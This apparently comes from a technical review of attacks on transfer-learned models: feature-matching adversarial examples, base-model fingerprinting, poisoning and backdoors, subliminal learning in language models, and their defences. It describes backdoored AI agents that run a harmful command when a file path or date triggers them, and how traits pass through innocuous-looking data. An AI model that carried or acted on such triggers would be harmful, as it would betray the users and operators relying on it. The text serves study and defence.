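Full fine-tuning protected the flower model from nearly all targeted attacks, but it doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues followed the official tutorial of PyTorch, a software library, to build a classifier that tells ants from bees. Targeted attacks succeeded 88.0% of the time when they trained only the last layer and 87.4% when they trained all the layers. They think the weights hardly changed because training was short and the learning rate low. The attack was also easier than on the 102-class flower model, because with two classes any wrong answer is the target. But that doesn't fully explain the difference, since untargeted attacks on the flower model, which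 also count any wrong answer, succeeded only 37.25% of the time. Whether fine-tuning protects a model probably depends on how much it changes the weights, and training every layer may not change them enough.

### Finding out which public model the company used

An attacker who doesn't know which public model the company started from can often find out, because there are few good public models for any common task. Wang and colleagues designed a test to identify the public model behind an adapted model in which the builder trained only the last layer. The adapted model's scores are $W g(x) + b$.

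For each candidate public model, the attacker prepares a picture whose features in that model are all close to zero. If the candidate is the right one, the first term nearly vanishes and the scores are almost equal to $b$. The numbers in $b$ turn out to be very similar for all classes, whereas an ordinary picture gives very unequal scores. The attacker therefore sends the pictures to the adapted model and looks for the candidate whose picture gets the most even scores.

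Wang and colleagues measured evenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the values are equal and close to 1 when one value dominates. They built seven adapted models, each from a different public model, and sent ten pictures per candidate public model. The average coefficient was at most 0.058 for the right candidate and at least 0.44 for every wrong one. The method also distinguished two releases of InceptionV3 with the same architecture but different weights.

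If no candidate produces even scores, either the public model isn't on the attacker's list or the builder trained more than the last layer. Both make the attack less likely to work, so the attacker can move on to an easier victim. The test requires the scores for all classes, which an attacker can't get from a door that only opens or stays shut. An attacker at the staff entrance could prepare one altered portrait for each likely public model and try them in turn.

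Wang and colleagues also tried the complete attack on models they built by following companies' own tutorials. With Google's cloud service, they identified InceptionV3 as the starting point and succeeded in 96.5% of attempts. With Microsoft's toolkit, set to train only the last layer, they succeeded in 99.4%. These models classified pictures of flowers, and the researchers submitted the altered pictures as digital files. At the staff entrance, the alteration would also have to work after the camera photographed it, which is harder and wasn't tested here.

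### Disrupting the match between the two models

The attack depends on a precise alteration and on identical features, and Wang and colleagues tried to disrupt each. Their simplest defence classifies three copies of the input image, each with random pixels deleted, and takes the majority answer. On faces, deleting about 40% of the pixels cut targeted success from 92.6% to 30.3% and clean accuracy from 98.55% to 91.4%, but untargeted success was still 92.47%. The defence failed on irises, where deleting only 2% of the pixels reduced clean accuracy to 51.93%. An attacker who expects this defence can also delete random pixels while computing the adversarial image, so that the attack doesn't depend on any particular pixels.

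The other defence changes the features themselves. The builder starts with a finished adapted model, unfreezes all its layers and trains it again on the same data, with a requirement that the features at layer $K$ differ from the public model's by at least a set amount. The results, in per cent, were:

| Task | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Targeted success after | Untargeted success after |
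|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 98.55 | 95.69 | 30.87 | 91.45 |
| Irises | 88.27 | 91.0 | 12.6 | 94.83 |

This reduced accuracy much less than ordinary full fine-tuning, which gave 75.85% on the same faces, perhaps because the retraining started from a model that already worked. It also prevented the public model from being identified with the Gini test. Training took about two hours instead of several minutes. Wang and colleagues saw no obvious way round the defence, since the attacker doesn't have the builder's data and can't repeat the retraining.

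Neither defence does much against untargeted attacks. These matter to the company because its door opens for any employee, so an outsider can get in if the model confidently mistakes them for anyone on staff. An outsider whom the model doesn't match to an employee stays outside.

Wang and colleagues also suggested building several models from different public ones and combining their predictions by vote, but didn't test this. They pointed out that an attacker could respond by matching features in all the public models at once. Zhu and colleagues' poisoning attacks already do something similar with substitute networks.

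### Attacks without a picture of the target

Feature matching requires a picture from one of the new classes. An attacker who has none could try to alter a picture so that it fools the public model, and hope that it also fools the adapted model. Wang and colleagues tested this with a strong white-box attack, and fewer than 0.3% of the altered pictures fooled the adapted models.

The two models share features but have different decision boundaries. If an alteration moves the features by $\Delta$, the public model's margin between classes $a$ and $b$ (the score for $a$ minus the score for $b$) changes by $(w_a - w_b) \cdot \Delta$. The adapted model has its own weights $v$, so its margin between classes $c$ and $d$ changes by $(v_c - v_d) \cdot \Delta$. Suppose there are only two features, with $w_a - w_b = (1, 0)$ and $v_c - v_d = (0, 1)$. An alteration that moves the features by $(-2, 0)$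 lowers the public model's margin by 2 and leaves the adapted model's margin unchanged. Feature matching avoids this problem by trying to reproduce all the target's features, including those the new last layer relies on.

Abdelkader and colleagues (2020), in *Headless Horseman*, had more success using the public model's own output layer. Their attack picks a class to which the public model assigns a fairly high probability for a picture, then pushes the picture towards that class, changing no pixel by more than 8 steps out of 255. It uses no information about the victim's classes, not even their number. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier that used a frozen public network, the attack raised the error from 22.10% to 66.19%.

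Random noise of the same strength raised the error to 44.38%, about half as large an increase as the attack caused. The victim model was already fragile, perhaps because its inputs were tiny images that the researchers had enlarged. The attack also ran for up to 80 steps, whereas the attack that Wang and colleagues borrowed looks for a minimal change that fools the public model, which probably alters the features much less. These differences could explain why only one attack transferred, but no experiment has separated their effects.

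Rezaei and Liu dropped the requirement that the picture resemble anything. Their attacker looks for an input that gives one feature a very large value, about 1,000, and keeps all the others at or near zero. If only feature $i$ is active and we ignore $b$, the score of class $c$ is $W_{c,i}$ times that feature's value. The model therefore predicts the class with the largest weight for that feature, and its confidence increases with the feature's value.

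Suppose a model has only two classes, with weights of 0.03 and 0.01 on one feature. In photographs of real faces, the largest feature value averaged about 24. At that value, the classes score 0.72 and 0.24, and the model is about 62% confident in the first. If the attacker raises the value to 1,000, the scores become 30 and 10, and the confidence rises above 99.99%. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights, because some class almost always has a larger weight than the rest.

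Rezaei and Liu adapted VGG-Face to recognise between 5 and 20 people by training a new last layer. With five people, 87.82% of the computed inputs made the model recognise one of them with more than 99% confidence. With 20 people, the share was 79.16%. Photographs of random strangers did so 12.60% of the time. An attacker can prepare such inputs once and use them against every model built on VGG-Face. The attack suits the staff entrance well, although the company has 65 employees and the tests covered at most 20 people.

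An extra class for strangers rejected every random face, but 78.24% of the computed inputs still got through. Training more of the copied layers weakened the attack, but Rezaei and Liu still considered it effective, and accuracy fell because there was little data. Checking for unusually large feature values was much simpler and worked better. No real face produced a value above 47.22, and when the attacker had to stay at 50 or below to avoid suspicion, the success rate fell to 0.0007%. The attack is therefore a serious threat only to builders who don't check feature values.

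### Targeted attacks that survive fine-tuning

*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts feature matching to an attacker who doesn't know the victim's task. The attacker chooses any picture as the target and trains a second network, the generator, to produce noise that can be added to other pictures. The noise should give each picture the target's features while changing its pixels as little as possible. The trained generator can then alter new pictures without a fresh search for each one.

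The researchers attacked ten encoders, each trained on CIFAR-10 with a different method. They counted a success when the victim's classifier gave an altered picture the same label as the target picture. The attacker doesn't choose that label directly and can't be sure it is correct, because he doesn't know the victim's classes. The count also includes pictures that already belonged to the target's class, which make up about a tenth of all pictures in a balanced ten-class task.

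Success averaged 93.35% when the attacker had CIFAR-10 pictures and the victim's task was STL-10, a similar collection of everyday objects and animals. It fell to 60.83% when the victim instead classified animals from a third collection, but was 88.63% on that same task when the attacker trained the generator on STL-10 pictures. The attacker's own pictures therefore matter, even though he needs none from the victim. The choice of target picture mattered less, as nine other targets gave average success rates between 83.69% and 100% on one encoder.

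The attack needed a separate noise pattern for each picture. When the researchers used one fixed pattern for all pictures, average success on the animal task fell from 99.97% to 9.13%. Knowing which encoder the target model used also helped a great deal, since a generator trained on one encoder had success rates from 3.61% to 99.87% when used against another.

Lei and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning by letting victims train the whole encoder on STL-10 before the attack. The attack's success rate averaged about 97% across six encoders, compared with almost 100% when the encoders were frozen. The lowest average for any encoder was 84.26%. They suggest that the encoder was already close to its final state, so fine-tuning mostly changed the new layers on top.

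That explanation fits the ants and bees result, where fine-tuning also changed the weights very little, but the flower result can still be correct. STL-10 has nearly the same classes as CIFAR-10, so the encoders needed little change, whereas a network pre-trained on everyday objects had to change a lot to tell 102 kinds of flower apart. The test also left out W-MSE and MoCo v3, the two encoders that had resisted the attack best while frozen, so an average over all ten might have been noticeably lower.

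Lei and colleagues also attacked the image encoder of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and their captions. The attack succeeded more than 97% of the time in eight of nine combinations of attacker's and victim's pictures, and 67.67% of the time in the ninth. Some larger models that answer questions about pictures pass the features from such an encoder to a language model. If the encoder is frozen, the argument about unseen layers applies to them too, because the language model receives only the features. But the CLIP experiment tested picture classification, where the attacker only needs the altered picture to be assigned to the target's class, one of ten. A model that writes descriptions might be sensitive to smaller differences between the altered picture's features and the target's.

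### When a little knowledge of the task helps

The same weakness affects encoders for signals other than images. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) attacked models that interpret electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Their attacker has a public encoder and 20 labelled recordings for each class of the victim's task, but never queries the victim's model.

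He averages the features of the 20 recordings to get a typical point $p_c$ for each class $c$. These points take the place of the missing last layer. For a new recording $x$ with the correct class $y$, he computes how closely its features point in the direction of each $p_c$, and changes the signal to increase

$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(g(x),\, p_y)}}{\sum_c e^{\cos(g(x),\, p_c)}}$$

This pushes the recording away from its own class and towards the others. Abdelkader and colleagues had already used distances to class averages in a similar attack on images, and found that it worked about as well as an attack that used a real output layer. Cong and colleagues added a correction that gives less weight to features that vary a lot between recordings of the same class, since 20 noisy examples can easily give a misleading average.

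The tests covered three general-purpose encoders and data on imagined movements, emotions and epileptic seizures. The attack lowered balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each class, by an average of 31.78 percentage points when the victim had trained only a final layer and 14.02 points after full fine-tuning. An earlier attack that used no task information lowered it by only 5.93 points across both kinds of victim.

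Fine-tuning thus removed about half of the damage, but not for every encoder. The attack damaged a fourth encoder, made specifically for imagined movements, more than any other. Even after full fine-tuning, its balanced accuracy on people not in its training data fell from 58.33% to 9.72%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. Cong and colleagues suggest that pre-training on the same kind of task preserves more of the structure that the attack exploits. If so, builders who choose a public model because it was pre-trained on a task like theirs also make the attack more effective.

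The 20 recordings per class came from the same collection as the victim's training data, which favors the attacker. In a harder test, the attacker had recordings of a single person from another collection, made with different equipment. Accuracy on imagined movements still fell by 16.70 points on average, compared with 20.06 in the first test, although the attacker now had 74 recordings per class. The attacker also had to alter the recording before it reached the model, which would be much harder for someone who could only influence the electrodes.

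### Whether robustness carries over too

If an adapted model inherits weaknesses through frozen layers, it might also inherit resistance. The usual way to make a network resistant is adversarial training, which replaces each training picture with the most damaging version the developer can find within a budget:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

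The inner step searches for the alteration $\delta$ that most increases the network's error, and the outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the network's output is correct even for the altered input.

Suppose that after such training, no alteration within the budget can move a picture's features by more than a distance $r$. A new last layer with weights $W$ can then change its preference between classes $a$ and $c$ by at most

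$$\|w_a - w_c\| \, r$$

If the model scores the right class above every other class by more than this bound, no attack within the budget can change the answer. The bound holds for any new task as long as the layers that produce the features stay the same. Adversarial training doesn't usually guarantee a particular $r$, so the bound shows why robustness can carry over, but not how much.

Experiments support the idea. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019), by Shafahi, Goldstein and others, traces robustness to the layers that produce the features and reports that builders can carry it to new tasks without doing adversarial training themselves. According to the survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), the researchers retrained different amounts of an adversarially trained network. Robustness on the new task was as good as before or better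 when they retrained only the last layer and the layers that rescale features, but accuracy and robustness both fell sharply when they retrained more.

Freezing therefore preserves the weaknesses of an ordinary public model, which feature matching exploits, but also the strengths of a robust one. Builders who fine-tune the whole model to protect themselves may lose the robustness they downloaded. Shafahi and the other researchers found that starting from an ordinary model could give higher clean accuracy than starting from a robust one. They closed that gap while keeping the robustness by using a technique from lifelong learning, the study of how networks can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones.

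Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate at its original task, but Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that this loss of accuracy may disappear once the network is adapted to a new task. One of their networks scored 56.78% on ImageNet with adversarial training and 73.66% without it. After adaptation to CIFAR-10, the robust version scored 97.27% and the ordinary one 96.08%.

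Salman and colleagues compared the best robust and ordinary models on 12 new tasks. When they trained only the last layer, the robust models did as well or better on every task. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, where the robust model reached 81.16% accuracy and the ordinary one 60.08%. With full fine-tuning, the differences were mostly small. The researchers suggest that robust features may be closer to the ones people use, but they leave the explanation open.

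These experiments measured accuracy on clean pictures, not resistance to attack after adaptation. The researchers chose the strength of adversarial training that gave the best accuracy on each task. The best strength for most tasks was about a tenth of that for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A builder who picks a robust model purely for its accuracy may therefore get one that protects against only very small alterations.

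### Making an ordinary encoder robust after download

Most builders can't repeat the pre-training of a public encoder, so they have to add protection afterwards. Adversarial fine-tuning does this on the builder's own data, but it can greatly reduce accuracy on clean inputs. For example, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) report in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* that an earlier defence, Gen-AF, raised accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%.

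Their own defence, ZePAD, uses three encoders. Two are public encoders that learned by different methods, and the builder fine-tunes both on adversarial examples. The third learns only from the builder's clean data. Each has its own classifier, and the final answer is a weighted average of the three. The weight of each classifier is proportional to

$$c = m \, e^{3(m - 0.5)}$$

where $m$ is its confidence in its favourite class. A classifier that is 90% confident gets a value of about 3.0, and one that is 50% confident gets 0.5, so the first counts six times as much. The idea is that the clean encoder will be more confident on ordinary pictures and the other two on altered ones.

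Lei, Yang and Zhang tested the defence mainly against AdvEncoder, an untargeted attack computed from the public encoder. No pixel could change by more than 10 steps out of 255. These are average accuracies over 11 public encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| New task | Clean, undefended | Clean, ZePAD | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, ZePAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.34 | 93.57 | 22.41 | 78.27 |
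| STL-10 | 82.63 | 82.51 | 52.03 | 73.13 |
| Traffic signs | 79.18 | 94.51 | 17.22 | 74.93 |
| House numbers | 66.41 | 94.59 | 13.11 | 86.97 |

The defence clearly helps against this attack. The large gains in clean accuracy on traffic signs and house numbers are less surprising, because ZePAD includes an encoder trained on those tasks and the undefended model doesn't. A builder with enough data to train such an encoder could have used it on its own.

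"Zero sacrifice" is also not quite accurate, because in another set of tests the defence lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.94 percentage points on average, and by 6.25 points for one pair of encoders. Although the attacker in those tests knew both public encoders, accuracy under attack was 80.05%, compared with 14.18% without the defence. On a harder task with 20 ImageNet classes, accuracy under attack averaged only 52.35%.

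Stronger alterations weaken the protection. When the limit rose from 10 to 16 steps per pixel, average accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for five of the encoders fell from 79.46% to 57.75%. Four other attacks also failed to defeat the defence, but like AdvEncoder they were all untargeted and predated ZePAD. An attacker who knows about the weighted vote could try to make both public encoders confidently wrong at once, a concern Wang and colleagues had about their own proposal. The tests also don't include the targeted attack with tailored noise that Lei, Yang and Zhang helped to develop.

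## What the three attacks share and how to tell them apart

Feature collision, the latent backdoor and the feature-matching adversarial example all have the same aim. In each, the attacker makes one input's features resemble another's by reducing

$$\| g(a) - g(b) \|^2$$

where $a$ is an input he can influence and $b$ is the one he wants it to resemble. The attacks differ in what he may change:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Whose features he copies | What limits him |
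|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | A training picture | The picture he wants the model to get wrong | The poison must still match its label |
| Latent backdoor | The weights and the trigger | The person he wants to impersonate | The model must stay accurate on ordinary pictures |
| Feature-matching adversarial example | The input at the time of use | The person he wants to impersonate | The alteration must be hard to see |

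The model gives an adversarial portrait the finance director's label, whereas training on a poisoned portrait causes the model to give that portrait's label to the person it resembles.

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, wrote a single objective that covers all three kinds of attack. In slightly simplified form, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{\theta \in F_\delta} \; \sum_{x_0 \in T} \; \min_{\|x - x_0\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x),\, c\big)$$

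$T$ is the set of inputs the attacker wants the model to put in class $c$, and $\epsilon$ limits how much he may change each one. $F_\delta$ contains the models whose outputs on other inputs differ from the original model's by no more than $\delta$. If $\delta$ is zero, he can only change inputs, and the result is an adversarial example. If $\epsilon$ is zero, he can only change the model, as in poisoning without a trigger. If he may change both but must make the same change to every input, that change is a trigger and the model has a backdoor.

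The formula describes only the attacker's goal, so it is the same whether a contractor changes the weights through poisoned photographs or a model provider edits the weights directly.

### The same visitor under three attacks

Suppose a simple door system takes three measurements of a face and combines them into one feature, $x_1 + x_2 + 0 \cdot x_3$. In the training data, strangers average 0.6 and employees average 1.4. The system admits anyone who scores above the midpoint, 1.0. A visitor with the measurements (0.4, 0.5, 0) scores 0.9, so the door stays shut.

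A poisoner adds four correctly labelled pictures of employees, altered so that they score 0.8. The system already has four genuine pictures of employees, so the new average and midpoint are

$$\frac{4 \times 1.4 + 4 \times 0.8}{8} = 1.1, \qquad \frac{0.6 + 1.1}{2} = 0.85$$

The visitor still scores 0.9 and now gets in. Three poisoned examples would have been enough, but two would have put the midpoint at exactly 0.9. The new boundary also lets in every other stranger who scores between 0.85 and 1.0. A real last layer uses thousands of features, so its boundary can shift near one target without changing most other people's results.

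To plant a backdoor, the attacker changes the weight of $x_3$ from 0 to 5. Ordinary visitors' scores stay the same because their $x_3$ is 0. But if the visitor wears something that raises $x_3$ to 0.1, his score becomes 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, the same as an average employee's. The trigger also works for an average stranger, whose score rises from 0.6 to 1.1.

For an adversarial example, the attacker does not change the system but adds 0.06 to both $x_1$ and $x_2$. The visitor then scores 1.02. The same change would raise an average stranger's score to only 0.72, so each person needs their own change.

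Putting every version of the visitor through every version of the system gives these results:

| System | Visitor as he is | Visitor with the trigger | Visitor with the adversarial change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90, refused | 0.90, refused | 1.02, admitted |
| Poisoned (midpoint 0.85) | 0.90, admitted | 0.90, admitted | 1.02, admitted |
| Backdoored (weight of 5 on $x_3$) | 0.90, refused | 1.40, admitted | 1.02, admitted |

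### Would a cleanly trained model make the same error?

The top row of the table suggests a test. If a cleanly trained model makes the same error on the same input, the attack is an adversarial example. If it doesn't, something changed the model during training. The model has a backdoor if the attacker can switch the error on and off by adding a trigger to the input or removing it. If the error occurs on the untouched input, the cause is poisoning without a trigger.

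A cleanly trained model has the same design and training method as the model being tested, but its training doesn't use the attacker's data or start from a public model the attacker has tampered with. The comparison should use several clean models, because models trained in the same way can disagree on a difficult picture. This test defines the attacks, but owners often can't run it because they don't have a model they know to be clean. If they did, they would use it instead of the suspect one.

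Each clean model also needs its own random numbers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can follow the agreed training procedure exactly and still plant a backdoor by manipulating its randomness. Nobody could tell the finished model from a clean one by inspecting it, but anyone with a secret key can cause an error by making a small change to any input. For an input of $d$ numbers, the change is about $d^{\varepsilon}$ in size for some small $\varepsilon$, compared with about $\sqrt{d}$ for a natural adversarial example. If $d$ is 10,000 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, these sizes are about 2.5 and 100, ignoring constants. An honestly trained model would not normally make the same error, so this still counts as a backdoor under the test.

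### Hard cases for the test

A **universal adversarial perturbation** is a single alteration that fools a clean model on every picture. The attacker uses it like a trigger, but by the test it is an adversarial example, because a clean model makes the error too. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes universal perturbations and backdoors as close relatives. Both add a feature that the model treats as evidence for a class, but an attacker using a universal perturbation has to find such a feature in the model, while a backdoor attacker puts it there. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), universal perturbations are usually less effective than triggers, which can work on any input and in any model trained on the poison.

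Ordinary objects can have the same effect. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier trained on the unaltered ImageNet data answer "tennis ball". They also cite an earlier finding that deer antlers do much the same with CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that such "natural backdoors" are common in clean models and as dangerous as planted ones. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, prefers the term "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan", another word for a backdoor, implies that someone meant to manipulate the model.

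In the PoisonForge experiments, models inserted the attacker's chosen word whenever someone asked for a poem. A clean model wouldn't, so this is an attack on training, but it is less clear whether the request for a poem is a trigger. It meets the broad definition of a trigger as any condition that activates the behaviour. It makes more sense, though, to treat this as poisoning without a trigger, because the attacker can't add the condition to any input he chooses. He can put a sticker on any traffic sign, but adding a request for a poem to a request for tax advice turns it into a different request.

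A backdoor trigger can occur in ordinary use, because whether something is a trigger depends on its effect on the model, regardless of who puts it in the input. Hu and colleagues made agents run a harmful command when a file path contained a certain company's name, and Pallakonda and colleagues used the system date as a trigger. Both are backdoors, because clean agents would not respond this way to the path or the date, and changing either one switches the behaviour off.

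Adversarial examples can also be used to poison training data. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) altered all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures to fool a network trained on clean pictures, changing no pixel by more than 8 steps out of 255 and keeping the correct labels. A new network trained on the altered pictures scored 6.25% on clean test pictures, compared with 94.56% after normal training and 10% for random guessing. Random noise of the same strength reduced accuracy only to 90.52%.

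The altered pictures contain real information about the wrong class. When the researchers altered pictures of dogs so that the clean network classified them as cats, the new network learned to associate those cat features with the label "dog" and later classified ordinary cats as dogs. To check this, they relabeled each altered picture with the class the clean network had assigned to it. Accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, although most of those labels would look wrong to a person.

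The same file can thus be used in two different attacks. An altered picture of a dog is an adversarial example when shown to the clean network, and poison when used to train a new one, because the new network then misclassifies unaltered pictures that a clean network gets right. The new network classified 99.99% of the altered training pictures correctly but only 6.16% of the originals, so the originals had in effect become adversarial examples for it.

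This poison works only if the attacker controls nearly all the data. When 10% of the training pictures were clean, accuracy was 85.34%, slightly better than the 82.30% from training on the clean pictures alone. Fowl and colleagues suggest using the method to protect photographs that people share online. In their face-recognition test, it reduced accuracy on the protected people from 86% to 8%.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from innocuous-looking data. They told one model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, often came to prefer owls too. Clarke and colleagues used the same effect to teach a model to answer in German by training it on lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the effect in models that also process images.

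Cloud and colleagues concluded that the two models had to share a starting point, arguing that if both begin with the same weights, learning to imitate the first model's outputs moves the second one's weights in a similar direction, whatever the outputs are about. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with small language models from the Pythia family in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They counted a training run as a success if the trained model preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every control model did. When both models were copies of the same one, 97% of runs succeeded, and the median success raised the probability of naming the animal by 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different initial weights and had seen their pre-training data in a different order, 19% succeeded, with a median rise of 0.8 points. A shared starting point therefore isn't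 necessary, but it makes a large difference, and transfer learning provides one whenever two builders adapt the same public model.

Part of the signal is just how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random ones drawn with the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. The random numbers kept between 40% and 92% of the effect in the Pythia models, and between 5% and 36% in the OLMo models.

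The strength of the effect also depends on how the builder trains the model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning and peaked at an intermediate width of LoRA adapter. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) attribute that peak to the earlier study's not tuning the learning rate for each width. With tuned rates, the effect was strongest in the narrowest adapters. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a model that favoured cats, a model with an adapter of width 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% after full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning can also pass on the preference with far more data, and Tang and colleagues observed this in Pythia too. Calling the effect a LoRA artifact is therefore too strong, though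 a builder who uses a small adapter does seem to run a greater risk.

The clean-model test attributes a subliminal preference to the training data, because a model trained on an unbiased model's numbers doesn't acquire it. The test can't distinguish poisoning, where someone chose the data to pass on the preference, from an accident with the same result. A subliminal preference can also behave like a backdoor. Nief and colleagues trained one model to prefer wolves while its standard system prompt was present. It mentioned a wolf in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt, but in only 12.9% without any system prompt.

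### Is a backdoor different from a natural feature?

The clean-model test depends on knowing how a model was trained. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a defender who has only the training data can't tell a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature without further assumptions.

Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any rule that gives 1 for some inputs and 0 for the rest, such as "contains cat ears". By this definition, "contains the trigger" is also a feature. One could object that the definition is so broad that it makes the conclusion trivial. They reply that their results need only minor changes if the definition allows only a restricted class of valid features, but any such restriction is an assumption about what a trigger can look like.

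Their next premise is that natural features can act as triggers, as the tennis ball and the antlers do. *EX-RAY* (2021), an earlier attempt to tell natural triggers from planted ones, accepts this but notes that natural triggers usually consist of strong features of the class they produce, such as the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird. It therefore treats a trigger as planted if its features differ from those that normally distinguish the original class from the target class. Size would not be a reliable guide, because natural triggers can be small and planted ones can be as large as any object. The method should catch a yellow square that makes a model classify stop signs as speed limit signs, but an attacker could evade it by building the trigger from the target class's own features.

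Khaddaj and colleagues also argue that an attacker can make planted data look natural. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and kept the correct label, "cat". The trained model then tended to classify other things wearing hats as cats. Somebody might have collected such photographs innocently, so neither the pictures nor the labels prove an attack. A defender who knows where each file came from may still be able to tell, for example if one contractor supplied every cat with a hat. This helps in practice, but it relies on information from outside the dataset, so it doesn't contradict the argument.

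The last premise is that nobody has a precise description of what natural image data look like. If we knew exactly how often cats wear hats in clean photographs, an excess of hats would be evidence of tampering. Classical statistical methods can detect corrupted data by assuming, for instance, that the clean data follow a bell curve, but we have no comparable assumption for photographs.

Every defence has to assume something. Some assume that poisoned examples have unusual features, but an attacker who knows this can make them look normal. Others assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. Some assume that training on poisoned examples doesn't help the model with clean ones, but this assumption fails when the poisoned examples have correct labels. One family of defences can guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples won't change an answer,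 but it requires the model to do well using only features that occur in many examples, and real tasks often depend on rare features.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $m(k)$ be the average result, on examples with a certain feature, of models whose training data contained exactly $k$ other examples with it. The feature's strength is

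$$s(k) = m(k+1) - m(k)$$

or how much one more example helps. If ten stamped pictures gave the attacker's label an average probability of 20% and eleven gave it 26%, the strength at ten would be 6 points. To measure this for a red square stamped on 1% of CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their practical defence uses a cheaper approximation to find and remove the examples with the strongest feature, and it worked against a variety of standard attacks.

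A natural feature could be stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues mention a rare dog breed, where one more picture can help the model a lot. The defence might then delete the dog pictures and keep the poisoned ones. They answer that the breed's features would in that case make a better trigger than the attacker's, so a defence has no reason to prefer removing the attacker's. This is convincing if the owner wants a model that is hard to manipulate, but less so if he wants to know whether his contractor is dishonest, because the defence would remove the dog pictures and leave the contractor's files.

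### When one attack helps another

An attacker who can alter both the model and the input does better than one who uses either method alone. Pang and colleagues showed this with an attack that adjusts the input to suit the current model, then retrains the model to suit the adjusted input, and repeats until neither changes much. Duddu and colleagues' example of a model provider who sells his knowledge to a client could work this way.

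In tests on pictures of skin lesions, Pang and colleagues limited the attacker to 20% of the alteration an adversarial example normally needs and 20% of the side effects poisoning normally has on other pictures. Under these limits, the model's confidence in the wrong class was about 25% with the adversarial example alone, about 40% with poisoning alone, and more than 80% with both.

A small alteration to the input can also greatly reduce the side effects. On traffic signs, 5% of the usual alteration cut them by more than 48%. Pang and colleagues explain this with geometry. Poisoning pushes the model's decision boundary outwards in a bulge around the target, and every other input inside the bulge also gets the wrong label. If the attacker moves the target a fraction $z$ of the way to the boundary, the bulge can be lower by the same fraction. For a shallow spherical bulge in $d$ dimensions,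 their formula reduces to roughly

$$\frac{\text{new volume}}{\text{old volume}} \approx (1 - z)^{(d+1)/2}$$

With 25 dimensions and $z = 0.05$, the volume falls to $0.95^{13}$, or about 51%. Images have thousands of dimensions, and for them the formula predicts a far larger reduction than the experiments found. It therefore explains why a small alteration helps so much, but does not accurately predict the size of the effect.

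Retraining a poisoned model on adversarial examples did not stop the joint attack. On the skin-lesion model, retraining reduced the success rate of ordinary adversarial examples to below 40%, but the joint attack still succeeded almost 80% of the time, with alterations limited to a thirtieth of the size. The joint attack requires a lot of control, since in these experiments the attacker prepared the model for one particular input.

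A backdoor can also show up when someone looks for adversarial examples. In the backdoored door system, $x_3$ has five times the weight of the other measurements, so it is the cheapest one to exploit. Adding just 0.02 to all three measurements gives the visitor

$$0.9 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 5 \times 0.02 = 1.04$$

and opens the door, while the clean system would give him 0.94. Real networks behave similarly. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that adversarial examples computed on a backdoored model have features very like those of pictures with the trigger, even though the search makes no use of the trigger. Adversarial examples from a clean model don't. According to *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), earlier researchers also found that altering a picture with the trigger often restores its original class, but takes many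 more steps than changing the class of a clean picture. They built defences on these differences.

### When a defence against one attack helps another

Adversarial training protects a model against small alterations, so one might expect it to protect against triggers as well. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found the opposite. They put a small patch on 5% of the training pictures, all from the target class and correctly labelled, and trained networks with and without adversarial training. The results, in per cent, were:

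| Pictures | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Accuracy under adversarial attack, ordinary training | Accuracy under adversarial attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.2 | 67.2 | 0 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1 | 99.9 | 0 | 48.9 |
| ImageNet | 3.9 | 65.4 | 0.1 | 18.4 |

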